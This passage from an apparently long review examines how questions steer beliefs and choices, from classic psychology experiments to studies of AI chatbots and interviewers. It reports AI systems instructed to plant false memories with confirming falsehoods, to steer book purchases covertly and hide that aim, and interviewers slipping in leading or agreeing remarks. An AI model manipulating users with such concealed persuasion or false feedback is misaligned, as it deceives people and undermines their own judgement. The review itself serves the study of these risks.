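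Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Their attitudes moved towards the false answers and were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had argued for the false answers than among those who had only confirmed them. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. The repeat and the delayed measurement make the study more reliable than most work on self-view, which rarely included either.

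A false record of what someone said influences them more than a question does, so "why" questions alone would probably produce smaller shifts than these. But a chatbot could easily combine the two. If it said, "Earlier you said security was your main concern. Why is that?" to a user who had said no such thing, it would be doing almost exactly what Strandberg and colleagues did. This might happen by accident if the chatbot summarized a long conversation carelessly.

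### Questions too extreme to accept

People do object to an assumption if it is extreme enough. William Swann, Brett Pelham and Thomas Chidester used this in *Change through Paradox* (1988), described in Knab's *Psychological Interventions to Improve Intergroup Relations in the Asylum Context* (2020). The participants held conservative views on women's role in society. Some answered ordinary leading questions that went against those views, such as "Why do you think that women make better bosses than men?" Others had to say why they sympathized with men who felt that women were "better kept barefoot and pregnant", an exaggerated form of the conservative position. Among participants who were very certain of their beliefs, the exaggerated questions produced the most change, in a liberal direction.

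The usual explanation is that people with firm opinions argue with a question that contradicts their view, and so end up defending what they already think. If the question pushes their view further than they would, they explain why they are not that extreme, and in doing so come up with arguments for the other side.

Knab used the same method in Germany to soften negative attitudes to refugees. In one experiment, 137 people approached on a city street answered eight questions. One group answered exaggerated questions, such as why they thought Germans would never celebrate Christmas again because of refugees. A second group explained why Germans would still celebrate it, and a third answered a neutral question about whether its meaning would change. Knab concludes from three experiments that exaggerated questions can make people with negative views more open to contact with refugees. Most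 of the outcomes were questionnaire answers, such as whether people intended to visit a café where Germans and refugees meet, and don't show whether anyone went.

Exaggeration can also become less effective when it goes too far. In *The Paradoxical Thinking 'Sweet Spot'*, Hameiri, Idan and colleagues (2020) gave 201 Jewish Israelis who already opposed free health care for asylum seekers one of four newspaper articles arguing against it, ranging from moderate to absurd. Among people with strong moral convictions on the subject, the second most extreme article prompted more reconsideration than the moderate ones. The most extreme article, which called asylum seekers a cancer, was less effective because readers rejected it.

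Researchers have also tested the method outside the laboratory. *Moderating attitudes in times of violence through paradoxical thinking intervention* describes a six-week campaign of exaggerated messages on billboards, on flyers and online in a small, largely right-wing Israeli city. Hawkish residents became less attached to attitudes that support the conflict. Billboards and articles contain statements, so this larger body of work is only indirect evidence about questions. The direct evidence comes from Swann's and Knab's experiments, which are both fairly small.

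These results make it harder to judge from an assistant's wording which way it is steering a user. Suppose a user is already determined to leave the insurer, and the assistant asks, "Why do you think only a fool would stay there another day?" The question seems to favor leaving, but she may well reply by listing the insurer's good points.

### Conversations on the doorstep

A 2014 study in *Science* suggested that a short conversation with a canvasser could lastingly change people's minds about gay marriage. The journal retracted it within months, after its first author admitted falsifying some details (Retraction Watch, *Science advances incrementally*, 2016). David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped expose the problems, then ran their own trial.

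Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied canvassing in Miami that aimed to reduce prejudice against transgender people. They recruited 1,825 registered voters through a seemingly unrelated survey and randomly assigned them to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Of these, 501 came to the door. The conversations about transgender people lasted about ten minutes, and the canvassers mostly asked questions. They asked voters to explain their views, to describe a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, and finally to say whether the conversation had changed their minds.

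Voters in this group became about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", relative to the recycling group. They were still more accepting three months later, when 385 people answered the survey. In the first two follow-ups, the groups did not differ in their support for a law against discrimination. A gap of 0.36 points on a seven-point scale appeared at six weeks, when the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question. They had registered beforehand why they expected this. The gap remained after an attack advertisement lowered support in both groups.

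This is much better evidence than a laboratory study with a questionnaire straight afterwards. Voters did not know the surveys were connected to the canvassing, and the recycling conversations provided a comparison with other people who had opened their doors. But the canvassers did more than ask questions. They said which organization they came from, told voters they might have to vote on the law, defined the word "transgender" and showed a video with arguments on both sides. Some also mentioned that they were transgender themselves. Broockman and Kalla acknowledge that they can't be certain which part of the conversation caused the effect.

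Later trials suggest that the questions were not the main reason attitudes changed. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters. In the experiment on immigration, arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories without judging each other, attitudes changed for at least four months, but only by *d* = 0.08, which would move a voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

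In an exchange of stories, the canvasser both tells and asks. Kalla and Broockman tried to separate the effects of the two in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), and found the clearest support for hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group. Erik Santoro and colleagues tested the effect of listening in *Listen for a Change?* (2025), a field experiment that began with 1,485 people. Hearing an immigrant's story reduced prejudice five weeks later. Careful, nonjudgmental listening made people think better of the canvasser but did not make the conversation more persuasive.

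The trials show that a friendly conversation full of questions can have a lasting effect when it also carries a message. The Miami trial does not prove that questions alone can change attitudes for months.

### Hypothetical questions

A hypothetical question can suggest a claim without stating it. In *Nonconscious and Contaminative Effects of Hypothetical Questions on Subsequent Decision Making* (2001), Gavan Fitzsimons and Baba Shiv asked some participants how their eating habits would change if strong scientific evidence showed that cakes and pastries were much less unhealthy than people thought, and might even have major benefits. Participants then chose a snack on their way to another room. Those who had answered the question were more likely to choose chocolate cake over fruit salad than those who had not.

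The effect was stronger when people thought harder about a relevant question, even though thinking carefully is usually good advice for resisting persuasion. They seemed unaware that the question had influenced them.

This comes closer to the job dialogue than anything in the survey experiments because people made a real choice, although it was trivial and came minutes after the question. The experiments also can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of the information, since participants may reasonably have suspected that such evidence existed. Similarly, "If the software firm lost its biggest client, what would you do?" could make the user imagine a crisis, or make her think the assistant had heard something.

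### Asking people what they will do

Even a question with no slant or hidden information can affect behavior. In 1980, Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. When a caller later made the request, 31% of them agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. Psychologists call this the question–behavior effect.

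Larger studies have found much smaller effects. In 1987, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that asking students whether they would vote raised turnout from about 62% to 87%. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the experiment with more than a thousand voters in *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout* (2003) and found no effect.

Two meta-analyses estimate the typical size of this effect. Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (2016) and found an average effect of *d* = 0.24. If half of people would do something without being asked about it, an effect this large would raise that share to about 60%. Angela Rodrigues and colleagues considered only randomized trials on health behavior in *The Question–Behavior Effect* (2015) and found an average of 0.09, which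 would raise the share to about 54%.

The lower figure is probably nearer the truth for important decisions, and may still be too high. Rodrigues and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Wood and colleagues included only published tests, so the same bias could inflate their average. They also found larger effects in students than in other people.

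The effect was larger for behavior that is easy and socially desirable, such as eating healthily or giving blood. Leaving an insurance company for a software firm is not easy, and nobody is likely to feel guilty about turning the offer down. Asking the user "Do you expect to accept?" would therefore probably make little difference to whether she accepts.

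## Experiments with AI systems that ask questions

In the experiments described so far, the questions came from a person or a printed form. More recently, researchers have tested AI systems that interview witnesses, help people reason, or favor certain products while helping people shop. Most of these systems also make statements, so it is hard to tell how much of their influence comes from the questions.

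### A robbery and a police chatbot

An early test comes from Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a store. After a few minutes of Pac-Man, 50 people went into each of four randomly assigned groups:

- The control group went straight to the memory test.
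- The survey group first answered 25 yes/no questions about the robbery on an online form.
- The scripted chatbot group answered the same 25 questions, one at a time, from what the researchers said was an AI police chatbot.
- The generative chatbot group also answered these questions from an "AI police chatbot", but here GPT-4 commented on their answers.

Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A witness who remembered no camera could answer no and still come to believe that the robbers had used a car.

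The memory test included a direct question about each false detail, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely No" to "Definitely Yes", and the researchers counted any answer on the yes side as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants took the same test again.

| Group | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later |
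|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of the five false details, not of people. The average person in the generative chatbot group accepted 1.82 of the five details, or 36.4%. Chan and colleagues sometimes mistakenly describe the figures as shares of users.

### Separating the questions from the feedback

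The survey and the scripted chatbot used identical questions and gave no feedback on the answers. Their results did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.59), so this experiment provides no good evidence that misleading questions do more harm when a chatbot asks them than when they appear in a survey. On the first day, both groups had significantly more false memories than the control group, which is the familiar misinformation effect. But the control group had answered no earlier questions. A better comparison would be a group that answered 25 questions without false details, like the group in Loftus's school bus experiment that got only filler questions.

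The two chatbots differed only in the feedback, which added 9.6 percentage points (*p* = 0.04). The researchers instructed GPT-4 to treat the false details as true and to use phrases such as "in line with the evidence" for people who accepted them and "not in line with the evidence" for people who didn't. When one person said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot called the answer correct, repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car, and added that the camera had probably filmed it. Another person doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, but later reported having seen one, after the chatbot replied that this answer did not match "the records we have" and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo.

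The generative chatbot group was 25.6 points above the control group on the first day. About 16 of those points also appeared with the scripted chatbot, which asked a fixed list of questions and needed no AI. The other 9.6 came from feedback that asserted falsehoods. This split is approximate because each group had only 50 people.

The feedback also makes it harder to interpret the result as a change in memory. Someone who hears that the police have a record of a tattoo may say she saw the tattoo because she trusts the police. McCloskey and Zaragoza raised a similar objection to the older experiments. People were also less sure of their false memories than of their true ones. On a scale from 0 to 3, confidence in false memories averaged 1.02 in the generative chatbot group, compared with 2.26 for true memories.

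A week later, the only significant difference in the number of false memories was between the generative chatbot and control groups. The gap between the two chatbots had shrunk only slightly, to 8.4 points, but with fewer than 50 people in each group, it was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.10).

The biggest change was in the control group, whose rate of false memories nearly doubled. Chan and colleagues suggest that people became confused about where their information came from. The first memory test probably contributed, since it asked everyone about a car and a tattoo. Direct questions like these also led to more false reports in Loftus's school bus experiment.

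It remains unclear who is most susceptible. People who knew chatbots well formed fewer false memories, but people who knew AI technology well formed more. Chan and colleagues tested 16 characteristics at once, so a few odd results are likely by chance. People who found the AI more trustworthy were not significantly easier to mislead, although Gudjonsson and Clark's model predicts that trust makes people more suggestible.

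### Questions meant to help people reason

Other researchers have built systems that ask questions to make people think harder. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an explanation from an AI system that was always right, and others got the same kind of information as a question. People who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than either other group. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people more eager to check other sources.

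Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, presents such questions as a way to stop people relying too much on AI, and warns that measures like this can backfire. In the experiment, the system had already classified the statement, and its question passed on information that the classification was based on. This was useful because the system was always right. If it were wrong, the question could backfire by leading people to a false conclusion that they would think they had reached on their own.

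Questions that carry less information seem to help less. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims. For each claim, people answered, could ask for a hint, and could then revise their answer. The researchers wrote the hints themselves, in eight styles, rather than testing a live chatbot. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, a direct hint would have been that Knight co-founded Nike, while the Socratic hint was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?"

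People revised their answers 79.8% of the time after direct hints but only 62.8% after Socratic ones, the lowest rate of any style. The Socratic hints did not significantly improve accuracy, and people took about 18 seconds longer per claim than with direct hints. People still became more confident after Socratic hints, as they did with every style.

The question about Nike is useful only to someone who already knows, or can guess, that Knight founded it. This may be why Sabouri and colleagues found no benefit where Danry and colleagues did. But each style covered only five claims, and no claim appeared in more than one style, so the claims could explain some of the differences between styles. Sabouri and colleagues call their study exploratory.

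One of the other styles was deliberately misleading, and its hints could include a leading question. For the claim that the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles (it is set in New York), the hint was a statement that the production company mostly works in Hollywood, followed by the question, "Won't they use the set in Los Angeles to film the series?" People revised their answers 75.4% of the time after misleading hints, but they became slightly more accurate overall. Sabouri and colleagues think people who notice bad advice look at the claim more carefully.

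That result is reassuring, but the experiment made bad advice unusually easy to notice. People learned after each claim whether they had been right, and each style had its own animal picture, so they could work out which adviser to distrust. A user who is deciding whether to change jobs doesn't get that kind of feedback.

### A chatbot told to answer with questions

An experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, comes closest of these to testing an AI that may only ask questions. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes the online experiment, in which 3,793 adults in the UK and the US faced a series of problems designed to bring out common errors of judgment. A control group had no help, a second group could consult a chatbot, and a third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. A fourth group also had to consult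 a chatbot, but BIT had told this "reflective" version to respond with open-ended questions, such as "What would a successful outcome look like?", instead of giving answers.

In one problem, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when the local library offered a better room for free. Half had paid a nonrefundable $300 fee, and half had paid only a $30 deposit. The money was gone in either case, so it should not have affected the choice. But in the control group, those who had paid the full fee were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel. When people had to consult the ordinary chatbot, it reduced this gap to 16 points by explaining that the library was the better option. The reflective chatbot did not reduce the gap significantly.

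The one difference the reflective chatbot made here was among people who had paid only the deposit. About 23% of them kept the hotel in the control group, and the share was about 7 points higher with the chatbot. Its open-ended questions may have moved some people towards the worse room, perhaps by encouraging them to look for reasons to keep it.

The reflective chatbot had its clearest effect on a moral problem with no agreed answer. People judged whether it was acceptable to divert a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of five, and to push a man in front of the train to save the five. Far more people accepted the first than the second. The reflective chatbot narrowed this gap by about 14 points, and the other versions had no significant effect. BIT suggests that the reflective chatbot made people notice the similarities between the two cases. If so, it changed their moral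 judgments without recommending either answer.

There are two reasons for caution. BIT also allowed the reflective chatbot to explain common decision-making traps, so its questions may not have caused the whole effect. Also, only 65% of people assigned to the reflective chatbot finished, compared with 94% of the control group. People who finished were younger on average and more likely to have above-median incomes than those who dropped out.

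Uneven dropout can create a difference even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people start in each group, and 50 in each would answer yes. If 30 of the people who would answer no get bored with the chatbot and leave, 50 of the 70 people left in that group would answer yes, or 71%. BIT tested the worst case by assuming that the missing people all had extreme answers. Some of the results, including those on moral judgment, could then shrink substantially or reverse.

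BIT then took the chatbots away and gave everyone two similar problems. The groups did not differ significantly, so neither the advice nor the questions had an obvious effect on how people reasoned without help. Longer use may have more effect. MIT News reported in June 2026 on a month-long study in which people discussed possibly fake news with an AI. When the AI asked guided questions, people tended to be better at spotting fake news on their own later, although the questions could slow them down at first. This association may not be causal, because people who were already better at spotting fakes may have had different conversations with the AI.

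### Assistants that ask what people want and then sell to them

A shopping assistant that asks what a customer likes may use the answer to find a suitable product or to sell an unsuitable one more effectively. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in the UK talk for ten minutes with an assistant based on GPT-4 and then choose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers had secretly told the assistant to favor one of the novels by emphasizing its strengths and downplaying its weaknesses, but not to lie.

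Werner and colleagues estimate that 36% of people would have switched novels if the assistant had favored the other one. The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant. If the choices in such a group would have fallen halfway between those of the two groups whose assistants favored a novel, the assistant changed the choice of about 18% of people, whichever novel it favored. About 39% did not notice that it was trying to influence them, but the effect was also significant among those who did. The choice was hypothetical, though, and the two books were similar enough that many people may not have minded which they got.

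One of the published conversations shows how questions can contribute to persuasion. The assistant was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic novel, to a customer who said they liked fantasy and crime. It admitted that *Kafka on the Shore* was the more natural choice, then asked, "It's always exciting to venture outside our usual genres, don't you think?" The customer agreed, and the assistant recommended *Norwegian Wood* as a good match for their "adventurous spirit".

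This is a leading question, and the assistant used the customer's answer as a reason to buy the book. In another conversation, a customer said they preferred character-driven stories to magical ones, and the assistant also recommended *Norwegian Wood*, this time for that reason. The assistant could therefore tell both people who love realism and people who love fantasy that the same novel suits their tastes. An auditor could test for this by stating opposite preferences in separate conversations and checking whether the recommendation changes.

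These conversations do not show how much the questions mattered, because the assistant also gave every customer long descriptions of both novels and recommended one of them.

The same is true of a larger experiment with newer models, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalog of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly labeled a fifth of the books as sponsored behind the scenes. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

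| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

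The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, or zero if the person noticed no bias. When the chatbot hid its aim, only 14.6% of people reported any bias. It also toned down its pitch, so fewer people chose a sponsored book, 40.7% compared with 61.2% when it didn't hide its aim. That was still well above the 22.4% who chose one with the search engine.

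Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made no significant difference. The increase came when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Salvi and colleagues also found that people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached warnings to the alternatives or described them only briefly and flatly. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. But the pattern resembles the job dialogue, in which the assistant never asks about the attractions of the new job.

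A small study hints that statements persuade better than questions. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against the opinions of 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards its position in 53% of these conversations, compared with 26% of the others. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data. On average, 67.9% of its replies contained a question mark with the data and 91.9% without it. But the researchers varied the data, not the number of questions, so they can't say whether asking less made the chatbot more persuasive.

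### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this protects people from persuasion. 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for a policy. One group got no notice, a second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions. The instructions included the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal.

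Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when people saw no notice and by 13.1 points when they saw the label. It rose by only 6.3 points when they also saw the instructions. The label probably failed because it added no new information. In each of the three groups, at least 98% of people knew they had been talking to an AI.

Salvi and colleagues had less success with disclosure. They warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and labeled those products "Sponsored." The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the change was not significant. Werner and colleagues also told participants that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and the assistant still influenced them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr may have found a larger effect because their notice showed people the chatbot's actual instructions,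 which the other two did not, or because people care more about resisting persuasion on policy than on which novel to read. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of their notice mattered, because everyone in the third group saw all of it.

Disclosure may also work less well against questions than against arguments. People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more in their heads, and it is easier to argue with a claim than with a question. In Swann's fishbowl experiment, too, disclosure had little effect once listeners had heard the woman's own answers.

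### Which experiments isolate the effect of questions?

The table shows what else could have influenced people in each experiment, and what the comparison reveals about the questions.

| Experiment | Besides asking questions | What it shows about questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, survey and scripted chatbot | No comments on the answers | Isolates a set of questions, but only against no questioning |
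| Chan and colleagues, generative chatbot | Gave feedback that asserted falsehoods | Isolates the feedback, not the questions |
| Danry and colleagues | Put a correct system's information into the questions | Compares questions with explanations |
| Sabouri and colleagues, Socratic hints | No statements | Compares questions with direct hints, but on different claims |
| BIT, reflective chatbot | Could explain decision-making traps | Mostly questions, but with heavy dropout |
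| Werner and colleagues | Described and recommended books | Does not isolate them |
| Salvi and colleagues | Described and recommended books | Does not isolate them |
| Wei and colleagues | Argued against people's opinions | Does not isolate them |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a policy | Isolates disclosure, not questions |

The best evidence on questions alone therefore comes from Chan and colleagues' survey and scripted chatbot, and it concerns false details in a video. The evidence on choices comes mainly from assistants that could also praise one option and criticize the other, so the 61.2% from the book experiment is not a good estimate of what an assistant could achieve just by asking questions.

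None of these experiments tested the method in the job dialogue, where the assistant can only ask questions and its slant lies only in which subjects it asks about. None involved an important personal decision either. People chose a book, judged a claim or gave an opinion on a policy, and had little to lose by going along with the AI.

The experiments also leave open how long such influence lasts and whether it builds up. Chan and colleagues tested people again after a week, but the questions were about a robbery they had watched once. A user might discuss her job with the same assistant every evening for a month, and the assistant could base each new question on everything she had already said.

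## What AI systems ask in practice

In most experiments with AI systems, researchers told the system what to do, so the experiments don't measure how often AI systems ask slanted questions without being told to. The most detailed counts come from studies of AI interviewers, because interviewers are supposed to avoid leading questions and researchers already have schemes for classifying what they ask. Few of these counts separate leading questions from other poor ones, such as yes/no questions or several questions asked at once.

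### Interviews about suspected abuse

In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (2025), Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, conduct 16 interviews in Japanese with child avatars, on-screen children whose software chose answers using rules based on research with real children. They gave the model a summary of each case and instructions that included "Do not ever ask leading questions."

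Each avatar had nine true details to reveal, but a poor question could also produce a false detail. If an interviewer asked an avatar with no history of abuse "Did your dad hurt you?", it might answer yes.

The researchers compared GPT-4 with 64 people (students, clinical psychologists and police officers) from earlier studies. Some had completed training that gave them feedback on their questions. The table shows averages per interview.

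| Interviewer | Recommended questions | Non-recommended questions | True details | False details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.69 | 17.69 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| Students, before feedback | 8.13 | 8.75 | 2.38 | 2.63 |
| Students, after feedback | 9.81 | 5.94 | 2.19 | 1.06 |
| Professionals, before feedback | 12.25 | 14.50 | 3.06 | 2.31 |
| Professionals, after feedback | 18.75 | 6.81 | 5.38 | 0.94 |

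GPT-4 averaged 17.69 non-recommended questions, which was not significantly different from the 14.50 averaged by professionals who had received no feedback. This is the fairer comparison, because GPT-4 had received no feedback either. Professionals who had received feedback asked fewer than half as many such questions as GPT-4.

"Non-recommended" is also a much wider category than "leading". It includes yes/no and multiple-choice questions, repeated questions, and questions that are too long or too hard for a child. GPT-4 asked one avatar, "did you do anything special or new when you spent time with your father" that day. A child can answer this with yes or no, so it counts as option-posing, but it hardly suggests an answer. A more worrying question was "Do you ever get touched by the teacher when you are playing soccer?" If the child had said nothing about touching, this question would introduce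 the suspicion that the interviewer was supposed to be testing. Järvilehto and colleagues report only the category's total, so we can't tell how many of the 17.69 were like this one.

The total may also be too high. Human operators classified people's questions, while the avatar software classified GPT-4's. GPT-4 often began its questions by repeating what the child had said, which can be good practice with real children, but the software tended to mark these questions as non-recommended because they were long.

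GPT-4's most obvious fault was wandering off the subject. In one interview, it asked a girl about nearly collapsing while playing with a friend. She replied that she loved anime, then mentioned the film *Madagascar*, and they ended up discussing its penguins. Järvilehto and colleagues suggest that developers train these models to respond helpfully to whatever a user brings up, whereas an investigator has to keep returning to a subject that a child may want to avoid.

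GPT-4 let the child's answers decide nearly everything it asked next, which is almost the opposite of directional questioning. The assistant in the job dialogue, by contrast, moved on to the next risk whatever the user said. GPT-4 probably produced so few false details because it seldom got as far as discussing abuse. An AI system can therefore ask many poor questions without pushing anyone towards a conclusion.

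### The effect of different instructions

In a second experiment, Järvilehto and colleagues removed the need to manage a conversation. They took 100 short excerpts from four real investigations and asked for the next question after each. The participants were 60 people with a background in psychology, 60 without one, GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. Both models first got the same instructions as the people, and then a version rewritten for AI models, which explained less and gave more direct examples of good and bad questions.

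| Who wrote the questions | Open invitations | Who, what, when or how | Option-posing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 5.4% | 59.3% | 31.4% |
| People without a psychology background | 4.7% | 54.5% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4, same instructions as the people | 10.2% | 47.2% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4, rewritten instructions | 67.8% | 28.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2, same instructions as the people | 0.5% | 16.3% | 74.1% |
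| Llama 2, rewritten instructions | 18.0% | 73.6% | 4.9% |

GPT-4 did much better than the psychologists when it was given the rewritten instructions. It used about as many option-posing questions as they did, and only somewhat more invitations, when both had the same instructions. The psychologists were also at a disadvantage because they had no specific training in investigative interviews and couldn't look back at the instructions while they worked.

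The 10.2% and 67.8% figures came from the same model doing the same task. A figure for how often GPT-4 asks open questions therefore means little without the instructions the model was given. Companies write their own instructions when they put a model into an app, so two apps built on the same model could question their users very differently.

Järvilehto and colleagues did not count leading questions in this experiment. They left suggestive questions out of the classification because deciding whether a question is suggestive often requires more context than the question provides.

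### Interviewing real children

In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested how children respond to an AI system's questions, which studies with avatars can't show. Each of 78 children aged six to eight watched a video of up to 90 seconds in which a man and a child talked, took photographs and had some physical contact that was innocent but could be a sign of abuse in another context. ChatGPT-3.5 then interviewed 40 of the children, with a researcher reading its questions aloud, and untrained university students interviewed the other 38. A child was interviewed by a student if one had booked the same time slot, so assignment was close to random but not fully random.

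ChatGPT and the students both received guidelines to use open questions, with a warning that leading questions can produce inaccurate answers, but both asked mostly closed questions. Closed questions, such as "Did he wear a hat?", made up 63.0% of ChatGPT's questions and 57.7% of the students', which was not a significant difference. ChatGPT asked only one fully open question in all 40 interviews, and the students asked 27. About 15% of the students' questions were repeated or irrelevant, compared with under 2% of ChatGPT's.

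ChatGPT averaged about 11 questions per interview and the students about 23. The children gave ChatGPT fewer false details (2.05 compared with 3.45), but this may just be because it asked fewer questions, since the number of false details per question did not differ significantly. ChatGPT still obtained about as many different true details as the students did.

Because Sun and colleagues knew what was in the videos, they could also check whether the recommended questions worked better. These produced more correct details per question than other questions did (1.58 compared with 0.97), but also more incorrect ones (0.18 compared with 0.12). Incorrect details made up about 10% of all the details children gave after recommended questions and 11% after the others. In this study, recommended questions got children to say more without making what they said much more accurate. The closed category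 mixed harmless yes/no questions with suggestive ones, so it could easily have hidden a larger effect of the suggestive ones.

### Research interviews with adults

Social scientists now use AI systems to interview adults about their work, studies and opinions. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built InterviewBot by giving a voice version of OpenAI's GPT-4o an outline and brief instructions. It interviewed 15 university students about their use of AI, and two researchers classified all 428 of its turns.

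InterviewBot was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 66 of its 230 turns with a question (28.7%) had more than one. The students often answered only the first. This could tilt a conversation even if the questions were balanced. If an assistant asked, "What could go wrong if you moved, and what would you gain?", the user might describe the risks and never get to the gains.

Zhang and colleagues had no category for leading questions, but they noticed that the bot's comments sometimes supplied an opinion. One student suggested that companies might use AI to generate data and to simulate situations for new employees. The bot called these great examples, then gave its own opinion that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes" before the student had said whether it would. Another student said afterwards that the bot had "spun its own, I guess, bias".

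In the same interview, the bot also asked about possible downsides, and it agreed with the ones the student described too. This looks more like a habit of agreeing than an attempt to promote AI. But if the bot asked only about benefits, the same habit would favor AI, because the bot would have only favorable answers to endorse.

AI interviewers may also ask far more questions than people do. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview about how they looked for help with their studies, conducted by either a trained person or a small AI model running on a local computer. The AI asked an average of 31 questions and the people asked 14, although the interviews lasted about as long in both groups (a median of 28.9 minutes with the AI and 28.3 with a person). The AI took about three seconds to produce a question, compared with 39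 for a person.

Part of this gap comes from the researchers' settings, which allowed the AI up to 44 questions. Seven of its 20 interviews reached that limit. The researchers also discarded four AI interviews from the first day, when the system malfunctioned and repeated itself, so the results apply to the repaired version.

Guven and colleagues told both the human interviewers and the AI to avoid leading questions but did not count how often either asked them. The AI asked about twice as many questions overall, so if 4% of the questions in both kinds of interview were leading, the average participant would hear 1.2 of them from the AI and 0.6 from a person. Participants could skip questions, and five of the 20 people interviewed by the AI did so, while nobody skipped a question from a person. Participants may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or they may have tired of the AI's follow-ups.

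A follow-up question can also add a presupposition without anyone intending it. In a sample screen from the same chat interface, a participant says they first thought about the green transition at about 20. The next message asks what "specific event or experience at the age of 20 led" them to do so. The participant may have picked up the idea gradually, without any such event, but the question still invites them to find one.

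### An audit that looked for leading questions

In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) tried to measure leading questions. Their system, also called SparkMe, and an existing one, MimiTalk, each interviewed 35 workers about AI and their jobs. Another language model then scored the questions for "cleanness" on a scale from Cairns-Lee and colleagues, where a low score means that a question adds content, presupposes something or judges an answer.

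The lowest score went to two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's. The researchers merged the top three of the five scores because their definitions were similar, which left a three-point scale. On this scale, SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973. Each question below the top score lost at least one point, so at most about 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's scored below the top. Mildly leading questions might still have received the top score, since it covered three of the original levels.

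The lowest-scoring questions are not especially alarming. One of MimiTalk's was "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?", which would be a reasonable follow-up if the worker had just said that none were. Another was a request for a recent example of an AI chat tool helping with a tricky computer problem, which presupposes that one had helped.

Five experts in qualitative or similar research also read ten transcripts from each system. They scored SparkMe lower than MimiTalk for avoiding its own assumptions and framing (3.75 compared with 4.20 out of 5), though the difference was not significant. In written comments, they described MimiTalk's questions as generally shorter and more neutral, and some of SparkMe's as "highly framed". SparkMe scored significantly higher for following up on what people said and for drawing out useful detail. An interviewer that builds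 more on each answer has more chances to put its own interpretation into the next question.

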